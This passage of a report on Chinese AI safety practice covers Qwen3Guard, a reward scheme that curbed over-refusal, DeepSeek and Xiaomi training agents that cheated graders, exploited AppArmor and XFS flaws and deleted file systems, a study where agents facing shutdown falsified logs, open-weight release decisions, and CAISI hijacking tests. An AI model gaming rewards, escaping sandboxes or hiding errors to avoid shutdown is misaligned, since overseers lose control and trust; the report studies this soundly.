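A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, labels an answer token by token as the main model writes it. A token is a word or part of a word. The team took an ordinary Qwen3 model and attached two small classifiers to its last layer, one for the user's request and one for the answer. At each token, the answer classifier computes

$$x = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}\,h), \qquad y_{\text{risk}} = \mathrm{Softmax}(W_{\text{risk}}\,x)$$

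Here $h$ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the text so far, and the two $W$ terms are weights learned in training. LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and Softmax turns the result into three probabilities, for safe, controversial and unsafe. A similar formula gives the category.

To train this, the team needed to know at which token an answer becomes harmful, but its data had only one label for each whole answer. It found the turning point automatically. For each token $i$ in a harmful answer, it took the text up to that point and had several language models continue it, giving $k$ continuations. The original Qwen3Guard then labelled the results. The token counts as suspicious if

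$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_{i,j} \ge 0.85$$

where $u_{i,j}$ is 1 if continuation $j$ is unsafe or controversial and 0 if it is safe. The team chose 85 percent because that threshold agreed well with human judgements in a pilot.

This test alone would flag tokens too early, since language models sometimes turn harmless openings into harmful text. So a larger model, Qwen3-235B, also judges the text up to that token, without guessing what comes next. The first token that fails both tests is the turning point, and it and every later token get the whole answer's label. For example, an answer might open with two sentences on the history of explosives and then give instructions for making one. Many continuations of the opening might be harmful, but the opening itself is not, so Qwen3-235B should pass it and the turning point should fall where the instructions begin.

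Stream Qwen3Guard raises a flag only when it finds two harmful tokens in a row, which avoids some false alarms. Its scores are about two points lower on average than those of the version that reads finished text. The team had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the first token Stream Qwen3Guard flagged was in that sentence about 86 percent of the time. It did less well on 569 samples that included the model's reasoning, which is longer and messier than a finished answer, catching the harmful content within 128 tokens in about 67 percent of cases. This weakness matters for a model like R1, whose reasoning was often more harmful than its answers.

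Stream Qwen3Guard needs much less computation than the older version to check an answer as it is generated. The older version has to process all the text so far again at each check. Checking a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens therefore means processing 16,896 tokens in total, compared with 1,024 for Stream Qwen3Guard.

The team also connected Stream Qwen3Guard to a system called CARE. When Stream Qwen3Guard flags a harmful passage, CARE deletes it and prompts the model to reflect before continuing, so the user may still get a useful reply.

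### Rewarding constructive answers

The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer harmful requests safely. It tried two ways of scoring answers in reinforcement learning. Under the simple one, an answer earned 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The other, a hybrid, used a separate model to give each answer a helpfulness score, $h$, and then applied these rules:

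- If the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is the lower of −10 and $h$.
- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is the lower of −5 and $h$.
- Otherwise, the reward is $h$.

If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, an answer with burglary instructions scores at most −10, however helpful it is, and an outright refusal scores at most −5. An answer that explains why this is a crime and suggests whom to call if the neighbour may be hurt keeps its helpfulness score, perhaps 3. The model should therefore learn to give a useful, safe answer when it can, and to refuse when the only alternative is harm. DeepSeek ranked answers in the same order when it tested R1.

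The team took its training requests, both harmful requests and jailbreaks, from WildJailbreak, a public collection. It had the model answer each one eight times and kept only the requests that got both safe and unsafe answers, because the model has nothing to learn from a request it always handles the same way. It tested the results on 2,210 other requests, 2,000 of them harmful. Figures in the table are percentages.

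| Version of Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refused | Wins on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness | Correct on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Simple reward | Off | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid reward | Off | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Original | On | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
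| Simple reward | On | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid reward | On | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

With the simple reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything, which made it safe but nearly useless. With the hybrid reward, it refused only about 5% of requests, although 90% of them were harmful, and most of its answers were safe. This is good evidence that safety training does not have to make a model refuse constantly.

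The hybrid model's safety results depend on the judge. The team's summary cites WildGuard's ratings, in which the share of safe answers rose from about 60 percent to over 97 percent. Qwen3-235B was stricter, rating 13.5 percent of the answers unsafe without reasoning and 16.6 percent with it. This is still a large improvement on the original model, which gave unsafe answers more than half the time according to the same judge. The team says the model kept its general ability, which is mostly right, but its GPQA score fell by almost five points with reasoning on.

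Like the filter, this work is about content safety. The team ran the experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the results do not show whether Alibaba trains its much larger flagship models the same way.

### Agents that cheat

The model that refused everything had found a shortcut to a high reward, and an agent with tools can find many more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that exploit the automated tests meant to check their work and reason openly about how to fool the grader. It calls such cheating common among modern agents.

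DeepSeek addressed reward hacking in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, its September 2026 technical report on that model. Concordia AI's October newsletter item on DeepSeek and reward hacking was probably about this report. DeepSeek says it used no new training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and put nearly all its effort into building better tasks for the model to practise on. Its defences against cheating are therefore practical.

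DeepSeek uses AI agents to create and check its training tasks. For a coding task, one agent takes a real software project, picks a point in its history, and writes a task to do from that point and tests for the result. Another agent sets up the project in a sealed container and removes any traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspection agent reads their attempts to look for mistakes in the task and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes the task and the checks start again. DeepSeek also re-examines a task whenever it uses it in a new training run, because a stronger model may find a shortcut that a weaker one missed.

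These checks did not catch everything. DeepSeek writes that it "frequently" saw agents try to cheat or accidentally crash their environments. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, including one in XFS, a Linux file system, and one in AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. Others got answers from package mirrors, servers that hold copies of software libraries, where a newer copy presumably already contained the fix they were supposed to write. Agents also deleted essential programs and, in some cases, the whole file system.

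DeepSeek now gives each sandbox its own AppArmor rules and strict limits on network access. If an agent crashes its environment, the attempt counts as a failure and the training system receives what DeepSeek calls a "repercussion" signal. This discourages crashes, but an agent that cheats without breaking anything would not trigger the signal, so DeepSeek still depends on the task checks and the sandbox to catch it. The sandbox relies partly on AppArmor, which agents had already attacked. DeepSeek has presumably patched the flaw they attacked, but AppArmor may have others that are not yet public.

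DeepSeek tries to prevent cheating in training to protect model quality, since a model that earns rewards for cheating gets better at cheating. The episode also matters for frontier risks because some agents exploited real vulnerabilities to achieve their goals, though nobody had asked them to attack anything. DeepSeek does not say how often this happened or whether any agent escaped its sandbox. The vulnerabilities were already public, and exploiting known flaws is much easier than finding new ones.

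DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, higher than any rival with a listed score (TNW, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*). DeepSeek had evidence that its model was good at hacking and that its agents sometimes hacked without instructions. It deserves some credit for publishing both facts, and it released the model's weights. Outsiders would have learned more from a test of how much the model helps an attacker.

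Xiaomi, best known for its phones, had a similar problem and searched for it more extensively. Its October technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes agents that were supposed to repair old versions of software projects. Some downloaded a newer version of the project and copied the published repair. Others could find traces of the correct solution in the files because Xiaomi had applied it while setting up the task.

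Xiaomi cleaned up the tasks and audited them during training, as DeepSeek does. It also trained the model on examples of faulty reasoning that kept the original mistake and spelled out the correction, so that the model could learn to recognise when it was about to make a similar mistake. Finally, it had a "hack agent" try to cheat on every task, closed the gaps the agent found, and repeated this until the agent could no longer cheat on any of them.

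Xiaomi's hack agent found many ways to cheat that the company had not seen during training and that its clean-up had missed. This suggests that DeepSeek's inspection agent would also miss some, because it looks for weak points in ordinary attempts, and an agent trying to solve a task only shows the shortcuts it happens to take. Xiaomi's hack agent could miss some too, since a stronger model might succeed where it gave up.

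### Who writes China's safety papers

The companies' papers are a small part of a growing literature. By Concordia AI's count, Chinese researchers published about 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety in early 2024 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. The database behind this count held more than 700 technical papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a spring 2026 issue of Concordia's newsletter.

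The database covers technical work, so it excludes essays on policy or law. The total also depends on what Concordia considers a safety paper. A paper on protecting an agent from hidden instructions could count as safety or as ordinary computer security, and research on agents has grown quickly. AI research has grown everywhere too, so the rise in safety papers does not by itself show that Chinese researchers have shifted their attention towards safety.

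The newsletter's spring issue gives a rough idea of who writes these papers. It lists 12 recent ones, and Concordia names the institutions behind 11 of them. Shanghai AI Laboratory appears on four, the most of any institution, and Zhejiang University appears on two. Companies appear on three, always with a partner: Tencent with Tsinghua University, ByteDance with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the telecoms operator China Mobile with Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Concordia names one of the seven main developers on only two of the 12 papers.

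This is a weak basis for a percentage. Concordia calls the papers it describes a small subset, chosen with agents in mind, and it often names only the leading institutions, so some papers may have company authors it doesn't name. A list of papers can also miss things companies publish in other forms, such as DeepSeek's account of cheating agents, which is a short passage in a long report on a model. Still, it looks very unlikely that the company share is anywhere near a majority.

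Tsinghua University and Ant Group, the financial technology company linked to Alibaba, wrote a security framework covering OpenClaw, according to AI Safety in China #26. OpenClaw is an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026 and drew warnings from several government agencies.

The subjects also differ. The companies' own work is mostly about what a model writes or how it behaves in training. Several papers from universities and state laboratories deal with agents that deceive people or resist control:

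- **Machiavellian helpfulness.** Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something malicious. In eight of them, the agents misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. When an agent thought it might be shut down, it falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Better reasoning did not help. Those models just broke the rules more openly and justified it.
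- **AutoControl Arena.** A Fudan University team built a system that writes its own tests for agents. Ordinary program code runs the files and databases, which have to stay consistent, and a language model plays the people. Weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing as legitimate work.
- **AgentDoG.** Shanghai AI Laboratory's guard model follows an agent's whole sequence of actions and explains where a failure started. The laboratory released it in three sizes, together with a benchmark of 500 agent interactions.

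The Machiavellian paper has an author from China Mobile, so the division is not absolute, but China Mobile is not one of the main developers and the study tested other organisations' models. The results are also a reason to take DeepSeek's cheating agents seriously, because an agent that has learned to hide its errors would be harder to detect by any inspection.

AgentDoG applies the idea behind Qwen3Guard to actions instead of text, and the laboratory built it partly on Alibaba's Qwen models. *PGuard* also uses several Qwen models, as the systems it protects. Alibaba thus contributes to other people's safety research by releasing weights, regardless of what it publishes itself. Researchers cannot attach a new classifier to the inside of a model that they can use only through a company's interface.

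### Safety teams

The companies rarely say who works on safety or how many people do, and CAICT did not publish their individual replies on the subject. Research authorship offers some clues. The Qwen team, which builds Alibaba's models, wrote the Qwen3Guard report, and Alibaba also has a security team that does safety research. Three people from Z.ai contributed to its joint framework with Concordia.

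ByteDance has set up a department for AI data and safety, according to the technology news site TechNode, which cites the Chinese outlet IT Home. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It has the same rank as Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

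Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called it a "new safety department" in an October headline. The duties TechNode lists are all data work: finding and cleaning training data, generating artificial data, setting standards and checking quality. Some of this is safety work in the Chinese regulatory sense, since companies must sample their training data and remove illegal content for the filing, and Wang's background would suit that job. None of the listed duties involves testing models for dangerous capabilities. The department's rank might give its staff more influence in disagreements with the people who build the models, but TechNode doesn't mention any power to delay or stop a release.

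## Release decisions explained by safety

Only two of China's main developers appear to have changed a release and publicly given safety as the reason. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for eleven days in August 2026. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released that autumn. Both companies were worried about cyberattacks.

### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. SemiAnalysis notes that paying customers could already use the model through Z.ai's API and coding subscription. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security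 partners and added safeguards to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the scores behind the warning. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about finding known flaws, the model scored 84.5 percent, just above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). That was a modest gain over GLM-5.2's 77.2. The model improved more at exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, more than three times GLM-5.2's 39 but about half as many as the best American models, Fable 5 (247) and GPT-5.6 Sol (293).

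Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" on the card and writes that it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that the company trained the model specifically for this by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both could be true, since a company can train for a skill and underestimate the result. But "emergent" makes the ability sound more accidental than it was.

The card has no release date. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology company noze, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days earlier than Z.ai had promised.

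The card does not describe any safeguards either. It covers benchmarks, ways to run the model and test settings, but does not explain what Z.ai changed during the delay or whether the published weights refuse the same requests as the hosted model. The technical report it cites is a February paper on GLM-5, published six months before GLM-5.3, so it cannot contain the results of the August tests. Z.ai does not appear to have published those results elsewhere. The card gives more detail on the conditions of its cyber tests than most Chinese developers do, but Z.ai already had the scores on the day it announced the delay, so they explain why it was worried but not what it did afterwards.

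### Safety measure or marketing

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public justification for delaying the release of open weights, according to eWeek.

A sceptic could still call the delay marketing, because Z.ai needed customers and a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also promotes the model. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence described the company's commercial position as "completely unsustainable". On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened its public ledger of flaws, with 2,436 entries from 269 open-source projects, and wrote on X that an open world needs "an open shield".

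The length of Z.ai's delay also fits the sceptical reading. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 ten days after announcing the model, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro after twelve days. A company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to delay releasing the weights, because nobody else can host the model until they are out. Z.ai's eleven-day delay was about as long as Moonshot's, so Z.ai may have given up almost nothing by citing safety as the reason.

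On the other hand, restricting exploit features to vetted partners probably lost Z.ai some sales. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model, which could help them fix flaws before attackers had the weights, although eleven days is not long for that.

Z.ai may well have delayed the release for both safety and publicity. The harder problem is that it set the length of the delay before it had finished testing, ended the delay early and published no results, so outsiders can't tell whether any result would have led it to withhold the weights. Zhipu had promised at Seoul to explain such decisions publicly.

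*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. The article suggests that the threat may be overstated, because British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 could not fully take over a program in any of 41 tasks. That result offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which completed nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks as K3 in Z.ai's own tests.

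### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro in October, it announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that vulnerability research had got into the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its reinforcement learning.

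To measure the effect, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. On Moonshot's own benchmark, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment, the unrestricted version scored 90.5 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent. Nobody outside the company has verified these results.

ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese report on the release of the weights, lists scores for other models on the same test and on two public ones. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the table has no score.

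| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October version | – | – | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro beat Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on all three hacking tests, even after Moonshot had deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 ten weeks earlier because it was too good at hacking. Weakening K3.1 Pro lowered its score by only about a tenth, probably because a model that codes well already has most of the skills it needs to attack software. K3.1 Pro also scored higher than K3.

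Whether Moonshot met its aim depends on which frontier it meant. The closed American models are well ahead on the public tests, so K3.1 Pro did not extend the overall frontier, and the unrestricted version might not have either. The removal mattered more among downloadable models, where the unrestricted version's 90.5 percent would have beaten DeepSeek's 85.7 and taken first place in the table.

This standard loosens as closed models improve, because Moonshot can release models that are better and better at hacking and still stay below the frontier. Criminals may not be able to use a stronger closed model, so its existence is not enough to support the usual defence that a release adds little danger if attackers can already get something as good.

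One advantage of removing data is that it leaves less to uncover than teaching a model to refuse, which hides an ability the model still has. However, users could train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot's licence lets them modify and fine-tune the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists only commercial conditions. Large hosting companies need an agreement with Moonshot, and very popular products must display the model's name.

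### Qwen and DeepSeek

Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek appears to have cited safety as the reason for delaying or altering a release. Keeping a model closed is not evidence of caution, because the reason can be commercial. Alibaba has kept several of its best models closed. After it released its third closed model in April, the Taipei Times (2026) attributed this to money, since giving models away does not pay for training and running them. Technicians at Moonshot told an Australian analyst in May that the research team preferred open release and the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

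DeepSeek had at least as much reason to hesitate as Z.ai. During training, it had seen its own agents exploit real security flaws, and V4.1-Flash has the highest score in the table on Moonshot's test. DeepSeek published the weights anyway and did not explain why it considered that acceptable.

### Regulating the service or the model

Chinese regulators have mostly concentrated on services. Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, describes the reasoning in The Cognitive Revolution. The most capable models have trillions of parameters and are too large to run on a laptop, so a person in a mental health crisis would use a company's app instead. The government therefore makes the company responsible for the app. American discussions more often start from the worst thing that anyone could do with the weights.

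The claim about size is right for ordinary people. ITHome calculates that K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, far more than a home computer can handle. But GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which by the same arithmetic compress to less than 0.4 terabytes. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold that, and anyone with a modest budget can rent one, so size won't stop a criminal group from running the model. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed versions and 410,074 downloads in a month.

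Most users of an open-weight model don't need to run it themselves. Scientific American reported that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, and that the weights would let other organisations host the model. Each of those hosts is also a service, but the Cyberspace Administration has no practical control over a host outside China that serves foreign customers. Its owner and local law determine whether it uses filters.

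Critics of open release also argue that people can remove the safeguards in published weights, and this is hard to dispute. R1 resisted few jailbreaks without DeepSeek's filters, even with unmodified weights. Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 that it would be unable to control how people modified the model.

The argument is weaker against a developer that removes the dangerous ability itself. Moonshot's result shows that filtering data helps a little. Labenz also saw a talk in Shanghai on a more precise method for models made up of many "experts", sections that switch on for different kinds of text. The speaker claimed that a developer could isolate harmful knowledge in certain experts and switch them off or remove them. If that worked, a company could delete those experts before publishing the weights. Labenz found no paper behind the talk, so the claim remains unproven.

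Labenz argues that Chinese officials seem fairly relaxed about open release partly because they think they can recall a model at home. They could press cloud companies to drop it, take it off download sites, and perhaps find a secret operator from its electricity use. He finds this plausible, and it probably is for large operators, but a copy on a private drive would be much harder to find. The Chinese government has none of these powers abroad, and the 37 compressed copies of GLM-5.3 would still be there if Z.ai deleted the original. Labenz considers this the blind spot in Chinese thinking, because a pathogen that someone made abroad with a Chinese model could also reach China.

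Service rules work reasonably well for the harms that China's filing process covers, such as illegal content in an app with millions of users, but they do little to stop a capable attacker who has a copy of the model's weights.

None of this proves that open release does more harm than good. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could not get closed American models to help investigate and used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported. Moonshot argues that open models also help organisations check old software that nobody else looks at. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute describing the cyber abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Defenders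 with access to the best closed models therefore have roughly half a year to find flaws before everyone gets similar tools.

The report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access between open and closed, and recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that developers can effectively reduce the risks. Z.ai published no such evidence with GLM-5.3. Moonshot published one comparison, which showed that most of the ability remained.

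### The draft export rules

The Chinese government has also begun to scrutinize the release of model weights. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, but nothing that strict followed. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and that they also considered the benefits of having Chinese technology in products around the world.

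On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Six of the AI items would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights or core private technology if the model passed any one of three tests:

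- **Computing power.** Training took at least 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it.
- **Size.** The model has at least two trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models did at the time, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. K3.1 Pro has since joined them.
- **Rank.** The model is among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things.

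The ranking test could apply to almost any leading model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash might need a licence simply because so many people use it. A model could even need one for ranking among the ten safest.

The draft reverses the filing's approach. The export rules would apply to weights, but a company could still offer the same model abroad through an app or paid interface without a licence, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). For the first time, the government would treat the release of weights as a separate decision.

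Safety is part of the stated reason for the export controls. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said they would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, citing attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly about protecting intellectual property. The three tests fit that reading better, since none of them measures danger. The controls on cyber tools relate more closely to safety. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on tools that write malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help find vulnerabilities would need a licence.

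It is unclear whether a general model such as GLM-5.3 would count as one of these tools. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at what a technology does and was designed for, not its name. On that basis, K3.1 Pro's filtered training might help Moonshot argue that its model is not a hacking tool. Moonshot announced the filtering a week after the draft came out and must have started it earlier, so the draft can't have been the original reason. But officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year, so Moonshot may have known what was coming.

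The draft would restrict open release less than it first appears to, because it excludes technology that is already public, and open-source exports could get an automatic licence. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open models. Early evidence suggests it is mostly paperwork. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release, according to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed this for some recent and upcoming models. But even an automatic licence would give the ministry a record of each release and a step at which it could later start refusing them.

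The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. ChinaTalk points out that, as a side effect, the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules are final and a licence can be required. A company that did so would have less time for the kind of testing that Z.ai gave as the reason for its delay.

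## Tests by the US government and by Chinese evaluators

Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The US government has published tests of Chinese models since 2025. These tests cover subjects that the developers often omit from their own reports, such as how easily an attacker can take over an agent. Chinese institutions test many of the same models but look for somewhat different dangers.

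The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its job also includes looking for backdoors, other security holes and "malign foreign influence" in what the government calls adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the center's change of name to CAISSI as recent. The center published its assessments of Chinese models up to September 2026 under the name CAISI.

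### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and it had built others with universities and other federal agencies.

NIST reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". CAISI listed many of the scores again in December, when it added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

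| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
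| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA | Doctoral-level science | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

The "over 20%" figure seems to be relative, since Opus 4 scored 12 percentage points higher than V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, which means it solved 22 percent more tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as V3.1.

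CAISI read the records of its agents' attempts at Cybench's 40 tasks and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online. It found none for R1 or R1-0528. The three cases could account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1, and only if CAISI ran each task once.

The headline comparison is with the best closed models. A company looking for an American open-weight model would have considered gpt-oss, which V3.1 beat on six of these eight benchmarks, losing only on the two cyber ones. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests.

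NIST also reports that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level on the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. The figure compares the total cost of completing the tasks, which can be higher for a model with a lower price per token if it generates many more tokens before answering.

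### Hijacking, malicious requests and official narratives

Agent hijacking means planting instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. CAISI treats it as a growing risk because agents increasingly handle data from outside sources. In the 2025 test, agents built on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

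A company cannot tell from a ratio alone how often its agent would fail. A twelvefold difference could mean failure rates of 12 percent and 1 percent, or 60 percent and 5 percent, and a company might accept a 12 percent rate for low-stakes work.

CAISI also gave the models openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of them and the American reference models to 8 percent. These figures measure whether a model goes along with a request, not whether its answer is useful to the attacker. CAISI later began measuring both, and found that jailbreaks often made another Chinese model's answers less detailed.

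CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published the scores by language. To calculate them, CAISI asks a model a set of questions and records the average share of the party's talking points that its answers agree with. In Chinese, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English the figure was 7 percent, and in Spanish and Arabic it was minimal. These scores aren't directly comparable with the September ones because CAISI had since enlarged the question set.

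The language pattern makes sense if the filing process caused it, because that process tests how a model answers the Chinese public on subjects such as state power and the national image. In that case, a foreign user who writes in English would see much less of the problem than the phrase "four times as many" suggests. A newspaper that used Kimi to summarise Chinese sources in Chinese would see more of it.

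### CAISI's later assessments

CAISI has since tested models from Moonshot and Z.ai as well as DeepSeek's V4.

| Model | Weights available | Assessment published | CAISI's main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
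| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Overall level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and on cyber with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Kimi K3 | 26 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 on cyber, well below the best American models |
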